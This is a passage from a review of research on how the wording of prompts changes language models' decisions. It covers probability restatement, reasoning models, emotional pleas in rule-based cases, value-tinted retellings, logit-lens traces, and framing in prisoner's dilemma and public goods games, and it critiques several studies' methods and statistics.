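These figures are a poor basis for ranking models, because the order can depend on how the scenarios are worded. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and tested three models on them. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had changed its choice more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 32.6% of cases. On the rewritten scenarios, Gemini changed its choice in 14.1% of cases and Claude in 32.0%.

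### Restating the probability in a standard form

If a model responds differently to the chance that an outcome happens than to the equivalent chance that it doesn't, one remedy is to state both every time. Zhang and colleagues call this probability canonicalization. The method finds the sentence that contains the probability, calculates the complement, and replaces the sentence with a standard one. For example, "a 60% chance of a positive outcome" and "a 40% chance of no positive outcome" both become a statement that the chance of a positive outcome is 60% and the chance of no positive outcome is 40%.

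They compared this with a gentler remedy, an instruction at the top of the prompt to identify both probabilities and base the advice on them, whatever the wording. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same 32 scenarios three times under each condition.

| Prompt | Recommendation differs between frames | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 36.8% | 0.36 |
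| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Conversational wording with the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities in a standard sentence | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The standard sentence reduced disagreement far more than the instruction did, to 6.7%, which is about the noise floor of 7.1%. The rest of each prompt was already the same under both frames, so replacing both probability sentences with the standard one made the two prompts identical. The remaining disagreement is variation between repeated runs. This remedy removes the frame from the prompt but leaves the model as sensitive to framing as before.

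Stating both probabilities in a standard sentence is still useful, and a hospital or bank that builds its prompts from a database can do it easily. It is harder when a user writes freely, because a person or program first has to recognize that "most people who tried this were fine" is a probability and decide what its complement is. The standard sentence is also a frame, since it always puts the good outcome first, and a different standard might lead to different advice. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the recommendations were consistent, not whether they were good.

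Adding the missing half of a description seems to reduce the framing effect less reliably than replacing the original sentence. In the card experiment, the "Benefits" card describes what each option could save and the "Worst case" card describes what it could lose, so a model that opens both reads both wordings. With four cards, GPT-4o-mini opened the "Benefits" card in 86% of runs and the "Worst case" card in 95%, so it saw both in at least 81%. Its framing gap was still 66 points. The framed options stayed in the prompt, and the model apparently kept responding to them.

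### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model could in principle notice that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, and they switched off the reasoning step in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instead cite Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), who compared 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and concluded that conversational models are sensitive to gain-loss framing but reasoning models are not.

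Ge and colleagues asked each model to choose between pairs of gambles and compared its choices with those of 360 people and of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) closely matched this agent's, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, the correlations with the agent were below 0.5.

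The claim about framing is weaker than it looks because the "loss frame" in this experiment changes the payoffs, so a sensible person can answer the gain and loss problems differently. One gain problem offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The loss problem reverses the signs, offering an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Someone who wants the most money on average should gamble in the first problem, where 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 beats 3,500, and accept the certain loss in the second, where gambling loses 4,000 on average.

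The scoring takes this into account. If p is the share of runs in which the model picks a particular option, such as the gamble, then

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A model gets the top score if it reverses its choice whenever the signs reverse. The formula gives some odd results for the problem above.

| Behavior | Gambles for gains | Gambles for losses | Frame consistency |
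|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff | Always | Never | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | Never | Always | 1 |
| Always takes the certain option | Never | Never | 0 |

The second row is the pattern that prospect theory predicts and the 1981 experiment made famous, and it earns a perfect score. A cautious agent that follows one fixed rule scores zero. This may partly explain why people scored as more consistent than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. The measure shows that reasoning models respond to a change in the sign of the payoffs much as an expected-payoff maximizer would, but it doesn't test how they would respond to two descriptions of the same payoffs.

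Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family and found that the versions trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the reasoning group, while ordinary chat versions did not. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They found no systematic change from the later stages.

Most of the conversational models came closer to maximizing expected payoff when they gave a one-sentence explanation, but often moved away again when the prompt asked for a mathematical one. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so the models may have chosen before doing any calculations. Ge and colleagues did not test asking for the explanation first.

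### The same models in different scenarios

Payne (2025) reached a different conclusion about reasoning in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. He tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its "thinking" mode, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each scenario has three options, each worth half a point on average: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. A point might stand for market share, a lead in a match or control of territory.

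Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2, and subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive number means the model took more risk when the story was about losses. The largest possible effect is 2.

| Scenario | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship match | +1.84 | +1.40 | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 |
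| Career change | −0.37 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Business merger | −0.20 | +0.12 | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 | +0.24 | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 |
| Border dispute in French | +0.12 | −0.16 | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 |
| Trade route | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The scenario made much more difference than the model. All five models took far more risk when losing the championship match and less risk when their career was in trouble. Claude Sonnet 4 gives the most direct comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes, because the same model ran in both. The average size of its effects over the seven scenarios, ignoring direction, was 0.57 in each mode.

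Some of these stories change the facts as well as the wording. In the gain version of the championship, the score is tied, and in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so a coach who wants to win has good reason to play differently. In the loss version of the career scenario, there are widespread layoffs in the person's industry, which makes a guaranteed job elsewhere more valuable. The two largest sets of effects in the table are therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

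The two versions of the border dispute are closer to equivalent. In both, a rival state has moved into a disputed region, and the player can negotiate, send matching forces or launch a full military operation. Each option has the same chance of success in both versions. The loss version describes a threat to territory that "rightfully" belongs to the player, while the gain version describes an opportunity. Together, the five models chose to negotiate 68% of the time in the gain version and 25% of the time in the loss version.

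The effect for o3 was smaller than for most of the other models, but it was statistically significant both here (p = 0.039) and in the maritime crisis (p = 0.005). With 25 runs per version and 35 combinations of model and scenario, the p-value of 0.039 alone would be weak evidence.

The written reasoning suggests that working through the numbers didn't help because the options tied, so o3's choice depended on other considerations. In one answer, o3 correctly calculated that all three options were worth half a point, then chose to send forces because negotiating would reward the incursion. In another, it made the same calculation but chose to negotiate because that carried the least risk. A model's written explanation isn't always a reliable guide to what caused its choice, but these two answers at least show that a correct calculation is compatible with either choice.

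Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation, with a starting point below zero in the loss version. The effect disappeared. When the models could declare the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, both took the certain half point in every valid answer, under both frames.

Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. However, the mathematical version removed the border story and also stated that the value of an outcome equals the change in points, which amounts to telling the model to ignore risk. Either change could account for the result. A test that kept the border story but stated this objective in plain words would help to separate their effects.

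Zhang and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that reasoning reliably prevents framing effects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both normally reason before answering, changed their recommendations in about a third of cases in the full set, close to the average for all seven models. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, classed Gemini 2.5 Pro as insensitive to framing.

These findings are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the prompt gives enough information to calculate which option is better. Ge and colleagues used gambles with different expected payoffs, so a model could identify the better option by calculating. Payne made the expected payoffs equal, and the startup prompts omit them. This explanation is a conjecture, since none of the three experiments varied the expected payoffs while keeping the wordings equivalent. A direct test would raise the gamble's chance of success in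 the outbreak problem from one third to one half and run one model on both wordings, with its reasoning on and off. If the conjecture is right, reasoning should close the gap between the model's choices under the two wordings when the chance is one half, but leave much of it when the chance is one third.

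## Emotional and value-laden stories around the same facts

Besides restating a probability or an outcome, as in the previous section, a writer can retell a whole case to stress a particular value or add an emotional plea. Two benchmarks from 2026 test such stories, with very different results. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang and colleagues reported that frames changed 28.6% of decisions on average in their benchmark, FRAGILE. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories changed approval rates by only 0.1 percentage points.

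### Retelling a case that has no stated rule

FRAGILE takes its cases from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court disputes and conflicts between social roles. Each case offers two options, and Hwang and colleagues changed the presentation in three ways. Value-tinted narration retells the scenario to stress one value, such as security or independence, without naming it. Temporal framing describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. Vivid framing turns one option into a scene of action, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

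GPT-4.1-mini scored each new version on whether it preserved the facts, but even some versions with the top score changed important details. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the version that stresses security, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it". A model that becomes more willing to sacrifice the child could be responding to the higher probability of disaster. In another case, money for a community's "immediate needs" became money for its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different policy. Changes this large may be unusual, since human raters gave the value-tinted versions an average of 4.51 out of 5 for preserving the facts.

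Three small open models answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counted as the decision. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed under each frame and, in brackets, the percentage that changed under a plain paraphrase.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
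| Temporal framing | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vivid framing | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

The headline figure of 28.6% matches Llama's overall rate of changed decisions. The rate was 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen, so the average of the three is 27.6%. Much of this change also occurs under paraphrasing. Value-tinted narration changed decisions 15 to 26 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, and temporal framing 7 to 18 points more often. The paraphrase baseline is a demanding comparison because it includes the effect of rewording as well as chance, but it doesn't show how often decisions change when the identical prompt is repeated.

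In the abstract that the machine-learning conference ICML lists under the title *FRAGILE*, Hwang and colleagues add that the changes consistently follow the frame's intended direction. This is unavoidable because they first recorded which option a model preferred, then wrote the frame to favour the other one. With only two options, every change of decision goes in the intended direction, including changes due to chance. A real test of direction would also include frames that favour the option the model already preferred, and check whether they produce fewer changes than a paraphrase.

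### Pleading with a model that has a rule to apply

Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases in which a model acts as a loan underwriter, a triage nurse or an official who hears grade appeals. Each prompt includes the rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version adds a story about insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a passage of similar length about a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700, which should lead to approval. Three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles bring the total to 162 prompts.

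Chun and Elkins tested eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama models. Each model answered every emotional and neutral prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 16,564 valid answers, the framing gap in approvals was −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.4, which is within their preset equivalence threshold of 3 points. Decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, a flip rate of 2.9%, and 88 of those changes were towards approval. Chun and Elkins attribute the changes to chance without comparing them with a noise floor, but the flip rate is so low that this comparison could hardly alter the conclusion.

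The third version of each case tests whether the models responded to the facts. They changed their decisions correctly in 82.2% of these tests, but in only 44% and 55% for two of the grade appeals. Because the models often missed a relevant fact in those two appeals, their failure to respond to a story there is little evidence of robustness. The neutral texts also weren't always neutral. One contains a request for a decision "strictly according to the admissible information and applicable rules", while the emotional version contains a request for an exception. That difference should have widened the gap between decisions on the two versions, so the near-zero result is more convincing.

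In the main experiment, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the story. Without this instruction, the gap was 1.0 point (interval −2.5 to 4.6). In a separate experiment, Chun and Elkins deleted the clauses in the rules that barred personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. The gap was then 2.4 points (interval −1.1 to 5.8), so an effect larger than their own threshold remains possible. The decisive requirements, such as the minimum credit score, stayed in the prompt throughout.

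The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 27 more persuasive stories, some of which hinted at relevant evidence. The gap was 0.6 points (−3.6 to 4.8), but the reported flip rate was 43.2%, far above the 2.9% in the main experiment. If about 34% of answers are approvals, as in a comparable set of prompts, pairing answers at random across cases would give a flip rate of about 45%, so the 43.2% may reflect how the researchers matched the answers.

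When a rule is clear, a story can have little visible effect. It could shift the probabilities without changing the choices, as with the decision model Jev, and Chun and Elkins recorded only the choices.

They describe the effect as about 100 times smaller than framing effects in people. The human figures come from other experiments, including 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Nobody gave the nine cases to people, so the comparison is rough.

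### Why the results differ

The choice of measure explains little of the disagreement. Chun and Elkins emphasize the framing gap, but their flip rate was also low, even though it came from single runs, which normally differ more than the majority decisions in FRAGILE. The direction of the frames doesn't explain the disagreement either. Hwang and colleagues always framed against the model's preference, whereas the emotional plea supported the correct decision in three of Chun and Elkins's nine cases. But in the other six, the plea never raised the approval rate by more than 0.4 points.

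The models don't seem to be the main reason either. Chun and Elkins tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, close relatives of two models in FRAGILE, and found gaps of 0.0 and −2.6 points. Hwang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Temporal framing changed more than 60% of these models' decisions in one set of triage cases.

A more plausible explanation is that one benchmark states a rule that determines the answer, while the other requires the model to weigh competing values. Chun and Elkins tested three relevant borderline cases. A loan applicant with a score of exactly 680 still met the rule, and the models approved the loan every time. A triage patient had intermittent confusion and vital signs just short of the thresholds, and the gap was −0.6 points (−11.1 to 10.6). In a grade appeal, the model had to judge whether an assignment that was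 40% complete showed "substantial progress", and the gap was 8.2 points (−1.5 to 17.9).

The grade appeal fits the explanation, but most of the shift came from two models. Llama-3-8B moved by 50 points and Grok 4.1 Fast by 36.8, so the other six must have moved slightly towards refusal on average. Each model had only about 20 runs per version, and Chun and Elkins treat the result as a hypothesis for further testing.

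A story may also have more influence when the rules allow exceptions. Across five immigration cases with 14,183 valid answers, the gap was 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. Chun and Elkins chose cases with few exceptions, but they note that a story of extreme hardship can still imply a legal claim to an exception. The asylum case, which depended on whether the applicant had filed in time, showed no gap even though it included accounts of torture.

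Some of the triage cases in FRAGILE have correct answers because they come from training material for an emergency protocol, yet temporal framing changed 55% to 79% of the three small models' decisions. Having a correct answer may therefore not be enough to protect a decision from framing, and the rule may also have to appear in the prompt. Temporal framing may also change the facts here, because it matters in an emergency whether an option helps right now or over the coming months.

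Other work on ethical questions also suggests that open decisions are unstable. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun examine changes in grammar, such as asking whether someone "should not" do something, and warn against assuming that harmless rephrasing leaves a decision unchanged. But a model's answer can change without its values changing. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), Huang points out that "no" can be a verdict, a word the model favours and the last option on the list at the same time. Hwang and colleagues balanced the order of the options by swapping their labels, so this problem is less likely to explain their results.

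The two benchmarks' results may also differ because the benchmarks use different types of story. Value-tinted narration rewrites the case itself, changing which facts stand out, whereas the emotional stories leave the list of facts intact and include a plea for a favourable decision. The frame in FRAGILE closest to an emotional plea is probably vivid framing, which changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. On that narrower comparison, the two benchmarks roughly agree.

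The available data can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the story type, because FRAGILE mostly combines open decisions with rewritten cases, and Chun and Elkins mostly combine firm rules with pleas. A direct test would use the mortgage case with and without the minimum score, and add either a plea or a retelling that stresses family security. One model would have to answer all four combinations, with a neutral version of each for comparison. If the rule makes the difference, both stories should have little effect when the minimum score is present and more when it is absent. If the type of story makes the difference, the retelling should have more effect than the plea under the same rule.

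### Traces of the frame inside a model

Hwang and colleagues also looked for the frame in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state h by the same matrix, so Wh gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

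They applied this method just before the model answers. In Mistral, the prominent tokens included "immediate" and "instantly" under temporal framing, and "escape" and "silent" under vivid framing. Value-tinted narration produced mostly word fragments with no clear meaning. In the ICML abstract, the researchers treat the readable traces as confirmation that the frame governs the decision.

The traces show only that information about the frame is present when the model answers. A model that has just read "immediately" may represent that concept without using it to choose. In FRAGILE, value-tinted narration changed the most decisions, though its trace was the hardest to read. Vivid framing left a readable trace but changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

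Chun and Elkins found something similar in DeepSeek R1. Whenever the prompt contained an emotional story, the model's written reasoning included a statement that the story was irrelevant. The approval rate was the same with the emotional and neutral texts in every case. Written reasoning isn't the same as internal activity, but here too the story left a visible trace and had no apparent effect on the decision.

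The logit lens also showed that cases where the decision changed diverged from the others mainly in the last few layers. Some divergence there is true by definition, because if the model switches from A to B, the order of their final scores must reverse, whatever the cause. A paraphrase that changed the decision would also produce a difference in the last layer.

An experimenter has to change an internal signal to show that it causes a decision. One method is to copy a hidden state from a run with the framed prompt into a run with the original prompt and see whether the decision changes. Copying one from a run with a paraphrased prompt would be a control.

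Hwang and colleagues tried to make decisions more stable by intervening on hidden states with a method called VALIGN. It adds an instruction to step back from the presentation, pushes the hidden state in a direction taken from the model's account of its own values, and removes four directions that vary most under temporal and vivid framing. The overall flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral, and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

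Without the removal step, Llama's flip rate under temporal framing rose from 13.3% to 45.6%, well above the unmodified model's 30.2%. The other parts of VALIGN therefore seem to make these decisions less stable, and the removal step compensates. This is evidence that the four directions affect decisions in the modified model. A researcher could test whether they cause framing effects in the original model by applying the removal step alone. The test should also include changes to the facts, because a model whose decisions didn't depend on the prompt at all would also have a low flip rate.

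### Telling a model to rely on its values

If a frame works by making one value more prominent, an instruction to decide by one's values might counteract it. Hwang and colleagues tested a general instruction of this kind in three positions. The table gives the overall flip rate in percent.

| Position of the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 28.6 | 21.9 | 32.3 |
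| Start of the prompt | 29.0 | 24.0 | 26.9 |
| End of the prompt | 29.6 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| System prompt | 20.8 | 21.0 | 22.0 |

Putting the instruction in the system prompt worked best, but the improvement came mostly from cases in which the model was nearly undecided. Hwang and colleagues separated decisions that changed with a large shift in the answer probabilities from those that changed with a small one. Large-shift changes fell only from 19.3% to 18.6% of cases in Llama and from 23.1% to 21.5% in Qwen. Small-shift changes fell from 9.2% to 2.2% in Llama and from 9.2% to 0.5% in Qwen. The instruction seems to have reduced the number of near-ties without weakening the frame's effect much.

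An instruction to evaluate the case objectively appeared to raise overall flip rates to 51% to 53%, about as often as two coin tosses would disagree. The rate was similar even for vivid framing. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shift the model's answers to the original cases, so some of the increase may come from the added instruction. The flip rate alone therefore doesn't show that the models became more sensitive to the frame.

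A model told to use its values must still decide which ones apply, and a frame may influence that choice. VALIGN, for example, instructs the model to "let your core values guide your judgment" without naming any. The prompt could instead give a specific objective, such as saving the most lives and breaking ties by treating the youngest patient first. That would make a triage decision more like Chun and Elkins's mortgage case, where the prompt supplies the standard for choosing.

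## Games with the same payoff matrix and a different setting

In a game, the outcome of a choice also depends on what another player does. A story can therefore influence a decision by suggesting how the other player will behave, even if every payoff stays the same. Most experiments of this kind use the prisoner's dilemma, because its payoffs give a self-interested player a clear best choice.

### Why defecting pays

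In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) tested language models with the matrix below. Each cell lists player 1's points first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are the same as in the first section's example, so player 1 earns more by defecting, whichever choice player 2 makes. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The difference, 1 + p, is always positive, so defecting is better whatever player 1 expects player 2 to do. The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if they both cooperated and earned 3 points each.

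Expectations start to matter if the players meet again, because defecting now may make the other player less likely to cooperate later. They can also matter in a single round if a player cares about more than their own points.

### What a name does to human players

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) ran the best-known experiment on how a game's name affects play. According to Mollerstrom's Harvard dissertation, 48 male college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". In a second experiment, 40 Israeli pilot trainees played the "Bursa Game" or the "Kommuna Game". In both experiments, players cooperated more under the community name. A blogger's notes on the article, *Paper – The name of the game* (2012), report a first-round gap in cooperation of 30 to 40 percentage points or more. The samples were small, so the true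 gap could be quite different.

The name might have made the players more generous or led them to expect more generosity from others. The pilot trainees expected more cooperation in the Kommuna Game, but that doesn't show which happened, because people who feel generous may assume that others do too.

In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these explanations. Pairs of students in Stockholm chose between A and B for real money. If both chose A, each earned 50 Swedish kronor, and if both chose B, each earned 20. If they chose differently, the one who chose B earned 80 and the other earned 5. A is therefore cooperation and B is defection. The game's name was the only difference between groups.

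In the first experiment, 448 students made decisions. Both students chose in some pairs, while in others a computer chose for one of them, cooperating as often as real students had when the game had the same name.

| Who decides | Cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" | Cooperated in the "Community Game" |
|---|---|---|
| Both students | 26.4% | 44.9% |
| One student and a computer | 26.8% | 28.7% |

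The framing gap was 18.5 points when both students chose and 1.9 points when a computer chose for one. This suggests that the community name did not simply make people more generous, because a real student still received the money when the computer chose. In a second experiment, the student who did not choose could see the game and the other student's choice. There was still no gap, so a wish to look generous is unlikely to explain the gap that appeared when both students chose.

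In the third experiment, one student moved first. The other stated in advance how they would reply to cooperation and to defection, so they didn't have to guess what the first student would do. The game's name made no significant difference to either student's choices. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that names affect people's beliefs about each other but do not change their preferences.

Their argument needs players who care about something besides their own money, since beliefs can't otherwise matter in a single round. Suppose a student dislikes getting ahead of the other player, and each krona of advantage feels like a loss of 0.6 kronor. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 80 − 0.6 × 75 = 35, less than the 50 from cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 20. The student wants to match the other player's choice, and if the other cooperates with probability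 p, cooperating is better when

50p + 5(1 − p) > 35p + 20(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/2. A name that raises p from 40% to 60% would make this student cooperate without changing what they care about.

This account doesn't fully explain the result with the computer, which cooperated as often as real students did. People may be generous only towards partners they believe to be generous, and a computer's choice isn't evidence of generosity. The students also didn't know how often the computer cooperated, so the name may have affected their guesses less.

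The statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The difference between the two gaps in the table has a one-sided p-value of 0.028, which would be about 0.056 two-sided. The third experiment could more easily have missed an effect because it used only students from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the original gap had been smaller (20.7% against 34.6%, p = 0.052).

Later work partly supports the belief explanation. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) report the result that gives their paper its title, *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. In a dictator game, one person divides money with a passive recipient, so the decider doesn't need to predict anyone's behavior. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) chose the dictator game for the same reason in *Do People Care about Social Context?*

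A competitive name can also increase cooperation. In the repeated game of *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about what others would do and expect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed framing effects and finds that preferences and beliefs both predict cooperation. A language model that cooperates more under a community name would therefore match only one of the patterns found in people.

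### From five settings to thousands of stories

Lorè and Heydari (2024) ran an early test in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 a payoff matrix and placed the game in five settings. In Robinson and Burden's summary, GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting and reasoned little about strategy. GPT-4 relied mainly on the structure of the game, though it often reduced games to two crude categories. LLaMA-2 distinguished the games better but also responded to the setting.

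Robinson and Burden thought that five settings were too few, and that a visible matrix would alert a model that it was playing a game. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write stories based on the matrix above. The stories covered ten topics, took place in the real world or an imaginary one, and involved two parties who were allies, enemies or neutral. There were 100 stories for each combination, or 6,000 in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B read each story twice, with the letters A and B swapped the second time. The prompt told them to consider only the situation described and to ignore any future dealings.

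The table shows how often each model cooperated in five of the topics.

| Topic | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| Global politics, 5th century | 41% | 50% | 58% |
| Social events | 45% | 48% | 66% |
| Sporting events | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |

The relationship between the parties also affected cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time, while Llama's figures were 54% and 40%. Average cooperation was almost the same in real and imaginary worlds, but there were large differences in particular cases. When the parties were allies in 5th-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of the real-world stories and 37% of the imaginary ones.

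Swapping the letters changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Position caused some of these changes, since the models usually cooperated less when cooperation came second. Every story appeared in both orders, so position can't explain the differences between topics. A simple statistical model given only the topic, relationship, world and order predicted 70% to 74% of the choices correctly.

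These differences don't show that the models neglected the payoffs, because the stories never state them. Robinson and Burden told the story generator to describe the consequences in words instead of numbers. In one example, the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, they have moderate success. If only the IMF chooses flexible terms, it gains "a short-term advantage in terms of influence". That outcome is worth 5 points in the matrix and moderate success is worth 3, but a reader could reasonably prefer moderate success. Stories about a football match and a treaty may therefore imply different payoffs, although the generator received the same matrix for both.

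Robinson and Burden point out that the choices varied just as much when a model's explanation correctly identified the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Recognizing the type of game doesn't give a model the missing numbers or a goal. It also seems reasonable to expect more cooperation from an ally than from an enemy.

### Shared and mixed bedtime stories

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, had copies of Llama 3.1 70B play one for five rounds. Each player receives 10 tokens per round and contributes some number t of them to a common pool. The pool grows by half and all N players share it equally, so a player ends the round with

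10 − t + 1.5 × (total contributions)/N.

In a group of four, each contributed token returns only 1.5/4 = 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player who wants the most tokens in a single round should contribute nothing. But if all four contribute everything, each ends with 15 tokens instead of 10. If one player keeps its tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, it ends with 21.25 tokens and the others with 11.25 each.

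Each player first read a prompt beginning "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story". Eight of the stories were about cooperation and two were nonsense. Some players received no story, and others were told to maximize their own reward. That instruction gave them a different objective, so the fairest comparison is between the cooperative stories and the nonsense ones.

When all four players had the same story, groups that read stories about teamwork contributed more over 100 games than groups that read nonsense. The ranking of the stories by contributions stayed broadly the same in groups of 16 and 32. When one player always contributed nothing, the others contributed less, so they were responding to the results of earlier rounds as well as to the story.

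In 400 further games, Großmann and colleagues gave each player a randomly chosen story. Players given the selfish instruction now earned the most, and players given certain cooperative stories earned less than those given nonsense or no story. They call this a reversal of the effect, but they also switched from measuring how much a group contributed to measuring how much each player earned.

The payoff formula would produce this reversal even if no player changed its behavior. Suppose one story leads a player to contribute 8 tokens per round and another leads it to contribute 2. Each player ends the round with 14 tokens if everyone in the group has the first story, and with 11 if everyone has the second. If two players have the first story and two have the second, everyone receives 7.5 tokens from the pool, so the first two end with 9.5 and the other two with 15.5. Because everyone gets the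 same share of the pool, players who contribute less always end the round with more than others in their group.

Contributions under each story in the mixed groups would show whether players behaved differently there. First-round contributions would be particularly useful, because players have not yet seen what the others do. The prompt also limits the conclusion, because it tells the model that the story influences its behavior, which is close to telling it to act the story out. Großmann and colleagues note that the cooperative stories are full of words about teamwork, and they don't interpret the result as evidence of human-like priming.

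### Twenty-five rounds under three prompts

In *Words Matter* (2026), Kořínek and Štekerová kept the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma constant over 25 rounds and compared a neutral prompt, a positively worded one and one about hunger. They paired Mistral, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 in 16 combinations, and the prompt had a statistically significant effect in 13. Positive wording raised cooperation by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the hunger prompt raised it by up to 80. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were highly sensitive to the prompt, while Llama 3.2 barely responded.

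The figure of 13 comes from a test that compares all three prompts at once. A significant result means at least one prompt differed from the others, so it doesn't show that positive wording and hunger each had an effect in those pairings.

In a repeated game, a small change in the opening moves can have a large effect on the cooperation rate. If each player copies the other's previous move, two players who start by cooperating will cooperate in all 25 rounds, while two who start by defecting will never cooperate. A prompt that changed only the two opening moves would then change the cooperation rate by 100 percentage points. The 80-point increase is therefore not comparable with a gap from a single decision, such as the 18.5 points among the Stockholm students.

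Some models cooperated conditionally and defected near the end. That pattern suggests they took some account of the game's structure, since a player in the last round has no future cooperation to protect. The hunger prompt could have changed what they expected from a partner. It could also have changed what the points meant to them, if a player with too few might starve.

### Swapping the rewards behind the words

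The experiments so far change the setting and keep the payoffs. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) instead keeps the words "cooperate" and "defect" and swaps their consequences. In the standard version, two prisoners who cooperate serve one year each and two who defect serve three. A lone defector goes free while the other prisoner serves five years. In the swapped version, "cooperate" is the selfish choice and "defect" helps the other prisoner. Two prisoners who defect serve one year each, two who cooperate serve three, and a lone cooperator goes free.

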